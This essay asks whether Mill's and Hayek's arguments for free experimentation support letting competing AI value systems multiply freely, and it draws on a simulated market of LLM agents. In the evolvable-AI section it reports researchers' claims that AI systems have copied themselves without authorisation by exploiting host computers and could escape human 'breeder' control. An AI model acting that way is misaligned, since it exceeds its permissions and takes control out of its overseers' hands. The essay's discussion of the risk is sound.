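# Do liberal arguments for free experimentation and competition apply to AI value systems?

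## What is being asked about competing AI systems

Several classic liberal arguments defend freedom on the grounds that people learn from it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people find out which ways of living are worthwhile by trying them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that market competition reveals facts that no planner could have known beforehand. Karl Popper added an argument about correcting mistakes, and Robert Nozick added one about sorting good communities from bad ones once people have tried them. All four wrote about human beings, but some writers now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. They prefer many competing AI systems with different values to a single authority that decides what AIs should value. Critics answer that people learned from competition only because they were there to judge the results.

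Suppose three companies sell access to AI systems. One system is obedient and does whatever the user asks, within the law. Another is protective and refuses requests that would harm the user in the long run. The third is thrifty and finishes every task as cheaply as it can, seldom stopping to ask. The companies compete for the same customers, investors and computing power, and each spends its earnings on running more copies of its system and training the next version from the current one. A legislator fears that whichever system multiplies fastest will soon set the standard for everybody. She proposes capping the number of copies each company may run and requiring a licence before an AI can start a copy of itself. A decentralist, meaning someone who wants many independent AI systems rather than one central design, objects that nobody yet knows which of these values are best, and that the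 cap would stop us from finding out.

The legislator has real counterparts. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about AI systems that evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, they want the "reproduction" of AI systems to stay under absolute and complete central human control. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks they overstate the danger but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that markets and democracy should govern the far future, AIs included, but also lists legal limits on AI reproduction as one way to stop cheaply made AI voters from outvoting humans.

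### The objection in steps

No single author puts the decentralist's objection in exactly this form, but its parts are all in circulation:

1. Nobody, legislators and AI companies included, knows in advance which AI value systems are best.
2. Trying many value systems side by side, in real use, brings out facts about their worth that nobody could have worked out beforehand.
3. When value systems compete for users, money and computing power, the better ones tend to spread and the worse ones tend to die out.
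4. When a bad value system spreads all the same, people can notice the mistake and undo it.
5. A limit on copying leaves fewer trials or weakens the competition among them, and no other method would teach us as much.

Therefore a limit on copying would keep us from learning which AI values are better.

Much of this comes from *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on philosophy and AI. The essay starts from Mill's point that humans are fallible. It argues that running more experiments in parallel leads to better selection, whereas a central project runs few experiments and judges them only by what its leaders can perceive and value. The mechanism it gives for premise 3 is that users, developers and resources leave approaches that fail and move to ones that work. For premise 4, Goldstein and Salib offer a modest version about democratic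 government. Voters can see that things are going badly and vote the incumbents out, even if they can't recognise the best policy in advance.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which supporters sometimes state conditionally. Goldstein and Salib write that competition between moral outlooks favours progress if open exchange "tends toward truth rather than mere memetic fitness", where memetic fitness is an idea's capacity to spread from mind to mind. The dispute is almost entirely about whether that condition holds.

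Even a decentralist who proves all five premises still has to weigh the lost learning against the risk. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, think the loss is worth accepting because, where the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, policy should address the worst of them without waiting for certainty. Boudry objects that this kind of precaution takes account of a technology's harms but not the benefits people forgo without it. What we might have learned from more trials would be one such benefit.

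### What spreads and what is good

An AI lineage is a line of AI systems in which each member comes from earlier ones by copying, training or design and inherits much of their behaviour. Developers already build such lines when they train an older model further (fine-tuning), reuse its training data or carry over its architecture. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models these three practices as inheritance. The analogy with biology is loose because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out, AI systems could pass on traits they acquired during use and could improve by design instead of relying on lucky mutations.

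In the thin sense used here, a value system is the set of goals and standards that guide what a person, group or AI does. Boudry argues that the "goals" of today's AI systems are narrow, context-bound targets with no self behind them, unlike the drives of an evolved animal. He may be right, but the thrifty system would still have a value system in this sense, because a standard of cheapness guides its work.

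Selection occurs when some variants become more common because others copy, fund or keep them more than their rivals. It requires variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants multiply. A variant's fitness is the rate at which it spreads, regardless of its worth. A variant can be fit because people judge it good and want more of it, or because it is cheap, addictive or hard to switch off.

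*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working example, a market of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any questions. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. A new agent replaced any agent whose balance fell below zero, and it continued the lineage of one of the five most profitable survivors by inheriting a reworded copy of that survivor's prompt.

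The researchers then tested two payment rules from the same starting prompt, running each ten times for 25 rounds. Under the first rule, a wrong answer cost 500 units and length cost nothing. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Under the second, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a short chunk of text) it wrote. An agent that wrote the opening average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Token use fell to 160, and accuracy fell with it, from 37% to 10%.

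The second payment rule didn't favour wrong answers, but it selected for brevity, which lowered accuracy because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working. The agents were not scheming, since they never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. To check that the rewording itself had not caused the fall, the researchers also ran a version in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy in that version rose to 67%. Over ten runs, the rise was too uncertain to count as a real change, but 67% was far above the 10% in the market that charged by the token.

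The experiment is a limited model of competing value systems. The agents passed on prompts for doing sums, a task the researchers chose because they already knew that length and accuracy go together in it. More important, the token market had no customers who could refuse to pay for wrong answers, so any answer earned the 100 units. A decentralist can fairly reply that real buyers would leave a service that is wrong nine times out of ten. But then premise 3 depends on buyers who check the answers and can leave, and a value system is much harder to check than a sum.

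The same runs bear on premise 5. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, and on average the leading lineage held 93% of the final population. Where accuracy paid, the leader held 47%, and about five founding lineages survived. Free copying can therefore use up the variety that the decentralist wants to protect. A cap on the number of copies that any one lineage may run need not reduce the number of different value systems on trial, and might keep some alive that would otherwise vanish early. (The decentralist's best answer is that the early vanishing is the learning. That answer relies on premise 3 again.)

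Other recent work separates fitness from worth in theory. The simplest case is *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), an artificial-life study of language models that reproduce with inherited variation. The models are selected only for how well they copy themselves, and they get better at it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats a program's fitness and its usefulness to people as two quantities, so a rise in fitness is good for people only where the two match. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that benefit people and receive help in return. Even though both sides gain, selection favours no behaviour that benefits humans when the accuracy of targeting is below a minimum. These results don't show that what spreads among AIs will be bad, but they do show that we can't assume something is better just because it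 spread.

### Who judges

If how widely a trial spreads is linked to its worth, the link may be that people observe trials and act on what they see. An evaluator is anyone whose judgement of a trial affects whether it continues, is copied or ends. Suppose some friends start a farm on which they own everything in common. The members live the trial, and each can stay or leave. Neighbours who never join watch how the members fare, and copy the farm or avoid it. The wider public sets the framework rules, which are the general rules on harm, property and exit that this and every other farm must follow. Each group knows different things about the farm, because members experience its daily life, neighbours see the harvest and the quarrels, and the public hears mostly about the disasters.

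The paying user of an AI system is the closest equivalent to a member of the farm, because the user lives with the results. The comparison is imperfect because members of the farm live with the consequences of their own values, while a user of the protective system lives with the consequences of the system's standards. The user can also judge the service without ever seeing the system apply those standards elsewhere.

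Developers play the part of the neighbours, but with far more power than neighbours usually have, since they decide which model becomes the parent of the next one and copy what works for their rivals. They judge models largely by tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* uses performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to represent selection pressure, on the ground that it drives funding and deployment. Müller and colleagues argue that even when humans control all the breeding, evaluators of a complex AI can examine only its outward behaviour, which limits their chance of catching rare, catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders worked this way for millennia, with no idea of the genetics underneath. His comparison is reassuring about traits that appear every day, but less so about a fault that appears once in a million tasks.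 A breeder might never see such a fault, while an AI system handling a million tasks a day would show it daily.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that before regulators can control the replication of AI systems, they need a reproducible way to tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to warrant control. According to the paper, regulators had no such method as of July 2026. A legislator who wanted to cap the number of copies of a system would have to choose the limit without one.

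The judgments of all three groups can have an effect only while people control which systems multiply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw this distinction in the abstract reprinted as The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In the "breeder" scenarios they describe, humans set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises from an open environment. Boudry places all present AI systems in the breeder category. Müller and colleagues answer that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They grant that evolution did not produce these abilities, but worry that the abilities could let AI systems escape breeder control, leaving people with less influence over what gets copied.

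### Better products and better values

People who defend competition among AIs often conflate the claim that competition improves AI products for users with the claim that it improves the AIs' own values.

Suppose one AI tax adviser is honest as a policy, while another is honest only where a client or an auditor could catch an error, and otherwise does whatever is cheapest. Their clients pay the same fee and, as far as anyone can tell, get equally good tax returns. Competition may make tax returns faster and more accurate every year without favouring the honest adviser. Similarly, when Pilgrim and colleagues made errors expensive in the arithmetic market, the product improved enormously, but nothing in the result suggests that the agents had come to care about the truth.

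Goldstein and Salib do not rest their case for liberalism on moral progress, because they think markets promote social welfare even when the participants are selfish and unethical. They say that a future in which values have stopped changing could still be among the best we can expect, as long as the agents who hold those values trade in efficient and democratically well-governed markets. By "welfare" they mean people getting what they prefer, and they concede that fixed values look more worrying if welfare consists in objective goods such as friendship or art. They also note that Carlsmith, who writes on the long-run future, disagrees because he assumes that a good future needs at least some power in the hands of agents who are trying to bring good things about.

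The AI researcher Millidge defends the claim about values. In a December 2025 talk, he argued that human kindness and fairness came from harsh competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. He said many AIs of roughly equal power might develop similar values for the same reason. If he is right, premise 3 could hold without any human evaluator.

The decentralist objects that a cap on copying would keep us from learning which values are better, so the objection depends on the claim about values. The familiar evidence for markets (more and cheaper goods, failed firms replaced by better ones) supports the claim about products. A decentralist could use this evidence to argue that the cap would leave people with worse and more expensive AI services. That might be a good reason to vote against the cap, but it would not answer the legislator, who wants to know what the winning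 system will do when no customer can check.

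## Mill on experiments in living and who judges them

The phrase "experiments of living" comes from the third chapter of *On Liberty*, where Mill argues that the reasons he gave for free speech in the previous chapter also support letting people act on their opinions, as long as they do so at their own risk. An experiment in living is a way of life that somebody tries and that people judge by how it turns out. Decentralists readily borrow the idea of trying different ways of life, but Mill's account of how to judge them is harder to piece together because he spread it over two books.

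### From fallibility to trial

Mill starts from the fact that people make mistakes. He thinks most of what they believe is at best half true, and that until they become much better at seeing every side of a question, they gain from having different opinions to compare. He applies the same reasoning to how people act. If nobody can be sure that the usual way of raising children or working a farm is best, some people should be free to do it differently, and everyone can see the results.

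Mill grants much of the objection that customs already hold the results of past trials. He thinks it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before we were born, and he counts tradition as presumptive evidence of what other people have learned from experience. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, the custom may not suit someone with an unusual character or unusual circumstances. And even when a custom is sound and suitable, following it merely because it is the custom does not develop a person's mind.

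Custom also keeps people from noticing the alternatives to it. Mill complains that his contemporaries have hardly any unusual wishes to suppress, because they never ask themselves what they would prefer. He ends the chapter by warning that people who have not seen diversity for some time soon cannot imagine it. A written argument won't help such people. They need to see somebody live differently, which is why Mill wants the worth of ways of life to be "proved practically".

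Mill expects three benefits from such trials, and they go to different people. Society gains discoveries, because people who depart from custom sometimes find better practices or show that an old truth no longer holds. But he thinks only a small share of mankind makes experiments that would improve on established practice if others copied them.

The person who makes the choice gains practice in observing, judging and sticking to a decision, even when the trial fails. Mill compares our mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. People who don't want to experiment can see a better way of living in someone else's example, without having to invent it. Mill also thinks that in an age of conformity, simply refusing to conform is useful to them.

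Only some of this applies to competing AI systems. The public may well discover something by comparing the obedient, protective and thrifty assistants. But only the people who choose get practice in choosing, and here they are the customers who compare the systems or the engineers who design them. Mill imagined "automatons in human form" that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and he thought that exchanging people for them would be a considerable loss. If AIs tried out the ways of living and people took the results on trust, people would miss out on developing their own faculties. Mill thought that development so important that he says he might have closed his argument with it.

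Mill also doesn't expect the trials to produce a winner. He hopes that some will turn out fit to become customs, but he says that a person with tolerable common sense and experience does best with his own way of life because it is his own, and that fitting someone with a life is no easier than fitting him with a coat. He credits Europe's progress to its many different paths, whose followers kept trying to suppress one another but rarely succeeded for long. Mill therefore supports at most half of the decentralist's third premise, that better value systems tend to spread while worse ones die out. If one AI value system drove out all the rest, he would have counted the lost variety as a harm even if the survivor was a good one. He didn't favor unguided selection either, since he denied in his essay "Nature" that the natural course of things is a standard for conduct.

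### What counts as success

Chapter 3 contains no test for telling a successful way of life from a failed one. Two years later, Mill published one in *Utilitarianism* (1861), his defence of the doctrine that actions are right to the extent that they promote happiness. He defines happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, but he thinks pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, so he needs a way to rank them. He could not appeal to intuition because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* explains, he held that all genuine knowledge, including ethics, comes from observation and experience.

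So to compare two pleasures, Mill turns to people who know both and can appreciate both equally well. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, he counts it as the more desirable. If they would choose it even knowing it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, he counts it as higher in quality. When these competent judges disagree, he treats the majority's preference as final. He sees no alternative, because even with pains, only people who have felt both can say which is sharper.

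Mill says that the test also covers a choice between "two modes of existence", so it can be applied to experiments in living. Among the friends who own their farm in common, a member who used to work her own land can compare the two arrangements. A neighbour who has never joined knows only one of them, and so does a member who grew up on the common farm and never left. The competent judges of a new way of life are therefore the people who have lived both ways, and early in a trial there may be very few of them.

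Their authority has a limit that matters for AI. They settle which life is more agreeable to the person living it, "apart from its moral attributes and from its consequences", as Mill puts it. Former private farmers can tell us whether common ownership is pleasant, but their preference doesn't show whether the farm deals fairly with its suppliers. Likewise, someone who has used both the protective and the thrifty assistant for a year can say which one she would rather have, but her preference is better evidence about the product than about the system's values. (The wording of the test does not restrict the judges to human beings, so whether an AI could qualify is an open question.)

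Mill also admits that people can lose the ability to judge. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings a "very tender plant", which dies in most young people if their work and company give it no exercise. He believes that those who sink into cruder pleasures have already become incapable of the finer ones, so their choice does not count against the finer ones. This is often plausible. Someone who has not read a book for twenty years may find reading a chore and be a poor judge of what it could give him. But it also lets Mill dismiss almost anyone who tries both lives and prefers the one he ranks lower, by saying that the person never had the capacity or has lost it. Unless we can check for the capacity without relying on what the person prefers, the test risks confirming whatever its user already believed.

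Comparing whole lives is a further problem, since nobody can live two of them from the start. A person can only compare an earlier part of her life with a later one, and the earlier part may have changed the tastes she brings to the later. In *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, Beaumont discusses the implications of the strictest reading of Mill, on which no amount of a lower pleasure can outweigh a higher one. On that reading, a person could never do best by giving up any quality for quantity, and most Mill scholars think this implication would make his theory untenable. A looser reading avoids the implication but requires the judges to weigh quality against quantity over many years.

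### Mill's own life as the experiment

In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson finds the clearest example of an experiment in living in Mill's own life. She treats his upbringing as a test of the theory of happiness he inherited from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of English utilitarianism. Mill's father, James, a friend and ally of Bentham, ran the experiment. He wanted to produce a leader for the next generation of radical reformers, so he started the boy on Greek at three and Latin at eight and strictly supervised his studies every day.

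By outward measures it worked. At twenty Mill had edited one of Bentham's major books and was already campaigning for the cause. Then, in the autumn of 1826, in what his *Autobiography* calls "a dull state of nerves", he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once. He realized he would not, and felt he had nothing left to live for. He found neither an explanation nor a cure in Bentham's theory. He began to recover through Romantic poetry, especially Wordsworth's, and came to think that people must cultivate their feelings as well as reform society.

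The post *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024), by the philosopher Eric Schliesser, quotes the test that Anderson draws from this episode. A conception of the good has to give a person a way of understanding herself that she finds compelling. It also has to explain her predicament, including why she broke down and recovered, and help resolve it. Feeling better is not enough, because a holiday might have the same effect. The test also depends on the person's own view of her life. An examiner who counted the languages Mill had learned would have judged the experiment a success, but only Mill could report that the life it prepared him for was empty.

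However, the episode is weaker evidence against Bentham than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the breakdown to the intensity of Mill's study and the weight of expectation, and a boy driven that hard might have broken down whatever theory of happiness his father held. Mill's recovery does support Anderson's interpretation, since the remedy was something Bentham's theory had undervalued. But similar episodes returned throughout Mill's life, so his new view did not resolve the predicament for good. The case does show that a trial can fail in a way that only the person living it can detect. It also shows that people can come to reject principles drilled into them since infancy, provided they encounter something else to compare those principles with.

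### Whole communities on trial

Anderson's test fits a single life, but many disputed arrangements, such as property rules or schooling, exist only when a group adopts them. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon extends Mill's idea to groups. His *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living* (2015) presents this extension as an alternative to public reason, the view that political rules are legitimate only if citizens can justify them to one another with reasons they share. In Muldoon's view, the justification of a political culture should depend on people's ability to reject the consensus and try something else.

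In the passages that Schliesser quotes, Muldoon says that large social experiments explore conceptions of the right (the terms on which people live together) as well as the good (what makes a life worthwhile). These experiments run continuously, and a diverse population discovers new terms of cooperation along the way. For Muldoon, justification comes through repeated discovery under a "permanent competition of perspectives". Schliesser draws out a condition that bears directly on AI, which is that a group's survival justifies its way of life only if how it survives counts as a success. Somebody must therefore hold a standard of success other than survival.

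A commenter on Schliesser's post questioned whether trials can supply that standard, arguing that trial and error can show which means achieve an agreed goal, but that people must settle the goal beforehand by other methods. Mill would answer that the preferences of the competent judges are evidence about the goal itself. That answer is harder to apply in Muldoon's diverse communities, because people with different ideas of a good life may live through the same experiment and reach opposite verdicts.

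Schliesser's historical case is New Lanark, the Scottish cotton-mill village that Robert Owen managed in the early nineteenth century. Owen was a self-made capitalist who later became a famous socialist. He believed that better housing and education would make workers far more productive, and that children who went to school before starting work would be more productive still and have longer working lives. By all accounts the village made him a lot of money. In *A New View of Society*, essays published between 1813 and 1816, he called the village an experiment and insisted that he was testing his principles rather than the villagers.

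Owen ran this trial himself and supervised it closely. He criticised an earlier attempt by his father-in-law, Dale, as only "partial", apparently because Dale had not controlled the whole environment and had left much of the supervision to others. The workers and their children lived under the trial's conditions. Owen housed, fed, schooled and drilled them, and taught the young his principles from a very early age. He also judged the results himself, looking for an orderly and productive population that committed fewer crimes and treated others more generously. He concluded that his principles were "applicable to all times, persons, and circumstances", and proposed to apply them to the whole nation from the top down.

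We can believe that life at New Lanark improved and still doubt that conclusion. Schliesser notes that Owen never shared his procedures or data, so nobody can say how careful his methods were. Owen designed the experiment, profited from it, chose the measure of success and wrote the report. Even if anyone had recorded the villagers' approval, it would have been hard to interpret, because Owen had taught many of them the standards they would judge him by. James Mill had drilled his son in much the same creed, but the son later read Wordsworth and found other standards to judge it by.

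Owen seems to have felt some of this himself. He spent much of his later life on small communities built from the bottom up, the best known being New Harmony. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues more generally that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected by an experiment can help design and interpret it. Her example is the abolition of slavery, after which Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with systems of free labour. The freed people's disputes over the terms of that labour were critical in shaping how their societies understood freedom. If the former owners had been the only judges, they might have counted a full harvest as success.

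An AI company that releases a value system is in roughly the same position as Owen. It designs the trial, profits from it, and chooses most of the tests. Its customers are freer than Owen's villagers because they can usually change supplier. But other people affected by an AI's decisions, such as a job applicant whom an employer's system rejects, may undergo the trial without having any say in it.

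### The limits Mill sets

Mill limits the freedom to experiment, most famously through the harm principle, which allows society to coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. In chapter 3 he says that people may carry out their opinions at their "own risk and peril" and that varieties of character deserve free scope "short of injury to others". *When Experiments in Living Go Awry* (Swan 2007) sets out the responses Mill allows. If someone violates another person's rights, society may punish him by law. If he hurts others without violating their rights, society may punish him through public opinion but not by law. If his conduct affects only himself, or other adults who accept it, nobody may coerce him.

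The restriction protects bystanders, but it also improves the experiment. People who suffer from their own mistakes have a strong reason to notice them, whereas an experimenter whose mistakes harm strangers can go on thinking that all is well. Mill's permission is hard to extend to AI companies because few AI value systems operate at the sole risk of whoever chose them. When a company releases an assistant that cuts corners, the company and its customers may benefit while the assistant's errors harm other people. Under Mill's principles, the public may regulate such a trial because it is no longer private.

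In the fifth chapter, Mill adds that nobody may sell himself into slavery. We normally let a person decide his own affairs out of respect for his liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, which defeats the purpose of leaving him free. Mill says the same reasoning applies far more widely, though practical life limits how far we can take it. Someone who can't leave an experiment can't use what he learns from it. A self-replicating AI that nobody could recall would raise this problem for everyone at once, so a Millian has some reason to support the ban on releasing such systems that Boudry accepts, as do Müller and colleagues.

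Mill also restricts liberty to people who can improve through free and equal discussion. This excludes children and what he called "backward" societies, for which he thought despotism legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He worked for the East India Company for almost thirty-five years, and few readers today would accept his list of exclusions. His criterion is easier to defend, because free experimentation leads to improvement only among people who can change their minds when they hear reasons and see results.

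### Pressure, persuasion and failed trials

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer who had served in the British government of India, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Also a utilitarian, Stephen asked what objection a utilitarian could have to compulsion that has a good aim, achieves it, and does more good than harm. He also denied that variety is valuable in itself, arguing that a nation of sober people would be less varied but better than one in which half the people were habitual drunkards. And he challenged the line Mill drew between people who can improve through discussion and people who can't. If Mill allowed rulers to coerce Indians for their own good, Stephen saw no reason to exempt an ignorant English shopkeeper.

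Mill died that year without publishing an answer, but *On Liberty* contains replies to much of this. He says that differences are good even when some of them are for the worse. In the fourth chapter he argues that a bad example usually does more good than harm, because onlookers see the painful consequences along with the conduct. A drunkard's neighbours, for example, learn about the harms of drinking, which a uniformly sober nation might forget. This reply depends on onlookers seeing the consequences and connecting them with their cause. Drunkenness meets both conditions fairly well, but a rare flaw in an AI system may meet neither.

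A deeper objection is that Mill treats the liberty principle as absolute, while a utilitarian seems bound to make exceptions whenever they would do more good. *Resolving Mill's Absolutism Problem* (Riley 2024) addresses this general difficulty rather than Stephen's book. It agrees that the principle conflicts with standard utilitarian reasoning but argues that it fits Mill's unusual version, which counts self-regarding actions and the agent's liberty as outcomes in themselves, along with what follows from them. That may make Mill consistent, but it would do little for a decentralist who wants to protect trials only for the knowledge they produce, since that decentralist should be willing to stop a trial once its drawbacks outweigh that knowledge.

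Stephen has the stronger argument about who can improve through discussion. Mill answers that society controls everyone throughout childhood, and can blame only itself if it lets many of them grow up unable to respond to reasons. This explains who is at fault when adults can't judge well, but it doesn't improve their judgment.

Swan raises a subtler difficulty by imagining a small town where John openly takes up an unpopular practice. Some townspeople want to bang pots and shout ridicule outside his house. Others propose to ostracise him until he stops. A third group plans only to talk to him individually about the research on the practice, and a fourth plans to avoid him and advise others to do the same. Mill would forbid the organised ridicule and the ostracism as coercion. He would allow the conversations and the private avoidance, because each person has a right to speak and to choose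 her company.

But if enough people avoid John separately, he ends up as isolated as if they had planned it. He may also give in to his well-meaning critics just to get some peace. Swan takes this worry from two Mill scholars. Jeremy Waldron points out that many actions, each within someone's rights, can add up to social coercion, and C. L. Ten thinks Mill gives too much weight to the intention behind an interference and too little to its effect.

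Swan answers that Mill wanted people to respect one another's individuality, not to guarantee that nothing they do will weaken it. So an honest critic may argue with John even if he gives up the practice just to avoid her, but a critic who lies to him acts wrongly even if he sees through the lie and carries on. Waldron thinks Mill can't give this answer, because Mill's concern for consequences should make him care about social pressure whether or not anyone intends it. Swan doubts that Mill's argument is consequentialist in that sense, and he accepts that his answer requires followers of Mill to tolerate more pressure to conform than they usually do.

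Even if Swan is right about what the townspeople may do, they can still learn the wrong lesson. When John quits to keep the peace, the trial ends before anyone has found out whether the practice was good for him, yet the town will probably take his quitting as proof that it was bad. Similarly, if customers leave the protective assistant because everyone they know is leaving, its value system can disappear, but its failure is only weak evidence about whether protectiveness is good. Mill's argument works only if people's reactions are based on what they learned about the trial.

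### Where the argument needs a judge

Putting *On Liberty* and *Utilitarianism* together, people have to exercise judgement at five points, and different people may do it at each:

1. **Starting a trial.** Somebody has to notice that the customary way is not the only one and pick an alternative that might be better. This person must be able to imagine ways of life that few people around her follow, and must understand the risk she is taking.
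2. **Living it.** The participant has to notice when the life is going wrong, including failures that outsiders can't see, as Mill did at twenty. He must keep the capacity to miss what the new life lacks, and he must be able to leave.
3. **Comparing it with other ways of life.** Competent judges need experience of both sides and an equal ability to appreciate each. They should also have some standard that the people running the trial did not teach them.
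4. **Copying or avoiding it.** Onlookers have to see the real results, failures included, and work out what caused them. They must also be able to tell whether a life that suits someone else would suit them, and change course because of the evidence rather than the pressure.
5. **Enforcing the limits.** The public has to recognise harm to people who never agreed to take part, which means hearing from those people, and it must have the power to stop the trial while stopping it still helps.

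## Hayek on competition as a way of finding things out

Mill's judges need to know a good deal about the lives they compare. Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist who argued against central planning for much of his career, thought that buyers and sellers who know almost nothing about one another can still find out things that no expert could have told them. He also gave an account of how moral rules arise that doesn't require anyone to judge the rules. The two arguments define success differently, as satisfying buyers in a market and as the growth of a group in his theory of moral rules. Readers often merge them, and Hayek encourages this in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) by calling competition a procedure of discovery "involved in all evolution".

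### Knowledge that no planner has

Hayek (1945) begins *The Use of Knowledge in Society* with the planner's problem. Finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic if one mind knew everyone's preferences, every resource and every way of using it, but nobody does. This knowledge is scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces, and only the people themselves know how much their various aims matter to them.

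Hayek concedes that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But he is concerned with local facts, such as an idle machine or a worker's unused skill. One of his examples is a shipper who makes his living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper can't pass on what he knows as a statistic, because a statistician would have to lump his ship together with others that differ in location and quality. So Hayek wants the "man on the spot" to make such decisions.

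The man on the spot knows only his own surroundings, but the right decision also depends on events elsewhere. Hayek argues that the man can learn as much as he needs about those events from prices.

### A shortage of tin

Hayek's example is a shortage of tin. Suppose a large mine floods. The owner and a few dealers know why there is less tin, and they raise the price. A soup company now pays four pence more for each can, which is steel with a thin coating of tin. Its purchasing manager has never heard of the mine, and Hayek stresses that she doesn't need to, because she has the same reason to use less tin whether a mine has flooded or somebody has found a profitable new use for it.

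How she economises depends on things she knows and the miners don't. Suppose three rival companies that all sold soup at £1.00 respond differently. The first keeps its cans and charges £1.04. The second changes to glass jars and charges £1.03. The third halves the tin coating and charges £1.01, but its soup now tastes slightly of metal. Each company is guessing what customers will put up with.

When the soup goes on sale, most buyers dislike the metallic taste enough to pay two or three pence more to avoid it, and the third company loses half its sales in a month. Households are happy with jars, but campers keep buying cans because glass is heavy and breaks. The third company gives up its thin coating and copies the jars, while the first makes fewer cans and sells most of them through camping shops. The tin that the soup companies no longer buy goes to a solder manufacturer, which has no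 good substitute and has been paying the higher price all along.

The third company has learned that its customers care more about taste than about two pence. The campers have learned that they will pay extra for a container that doesn't break, which many of them had never had to think about. Tin has moved towards the people who will pay most for it, without anyone having to know everything that happened. Hayek calls it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people can start using a material more sparingly without being ordered to, when perhaps only a handful know the reason.

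The customers decided which trial counted as a success. The thin coating was the cheapest of the three ideas, and it failed because people who tasted the soup didn't want it. It would probably have succeeded if the companies had sold only to prisons, where the buyer doesn't eat the soup and the people who eat it can't choose another.

Hayek argues that the value of tin depends on how much of it there is and how hard it is to get, as well as on what customers choose to buy. He therefore rejects as simply untrue the economist Joseph Schumpeter's claim that when consumers value goods, they thereby also value the means of producing them. The price of tin reflected the soup customers' choices about soup, together with facts about mines that they knew nothing about.

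They also judged only what they could notice. If the thin coating had left no taste but made people ill twenty years later, it would have beaten the jars. A family short of money might have bought the metallic soup even though they disliked it as much as anyone. Hayek accepts something close to this last point in his 1968 lecture on competition, where he says that the market doesn't in general satisfy the needs most people think important before the less important ones.

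### No answer key

That lecture, given in German and translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), goes further than the 1945 essay. In it, Hayek argues that competition brings out facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused, including which things are scarce and even which things are goods at all. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, explains that defenders of free markets claim both that competition uses knowledge people already have and that it creates new knowledge through innovation. In the tin example, the solder maker's knowledge that he had no substitute is of the first kind, and what a company learned about how soup in jars would sell by trying it is of the second.

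Hayek compares competition to sports events, examinations and prizes for poems. It would be absurd to hold such contests if we knew beforehand who would win. He admits that competition is therefore worth having only where we don't know the relevant facts, which leaves us nothing to check its results against. A fourth container, say a waxed carton, might have pleased everyone and cost less than a jar, but if nobody tried it, we can't tell how far the market's result fell short.

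Researchers can test competition in an artificial setting in which they know all the facts already. Hayek grants this, but thinks the result would be of little interest. (The market of AI agents doing sums was a setting of this kind, since the researchers could count the wrong answers only because they had the right ones.)

Hayek thinks we can still judge the market "from the bottom up", by asking what any other available method would have produced, instead of measuring it against an ideal that no known method can reach. His example of an alternative is a rule that only producers approved by the authorities may make a particular good. The legislator's licence for self-copying AIs comes close to this, so a follower of Hayek would want strong reasons for it. A cap that applied equally to every company would look more like the general rules Hayek accepts.

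We can also compare societies that rely on competition with societies that don't. Hayek believes the history of civilisation emphatically supports competition. The comparison is fair evidence for ordinary goods, because nearly everyone agrees that full shops are better than empty ones, although the societies also differ in many other ways. It works less well for values, because it requires a standard that both sides accept, and people with different values may disagree about which society has done better.

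Hayek denies that the market has any single standard of success. In a firm, somebody ranks the aims and directs resources towards them, but a market has no such ranking because the people in it pursue different and often conflicting aims. Hayek calls this kind of order a "catallaxy" to distinguish it from an economy in the strict sense. He claims only that the market improves the prospects of a person picked at random, whatever her aims.

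Producers don't have to be convinced either. The third soup company copied the jars because it was losing money, and its managers may still think a little metal doesn't matter. Hayek calls this pressure "impersonal coercion" and sees it as an advantage of competition, because it lets a few people willing to experiment change the habits of a cautious majority. Mill, by contrast, wanted people to copy a trial because they had learned something from it. In Hayek's market, the managers can copy the jars without learning why they are better, as long as customers have found out which soup they prefer.

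### Buchanan's stricter version

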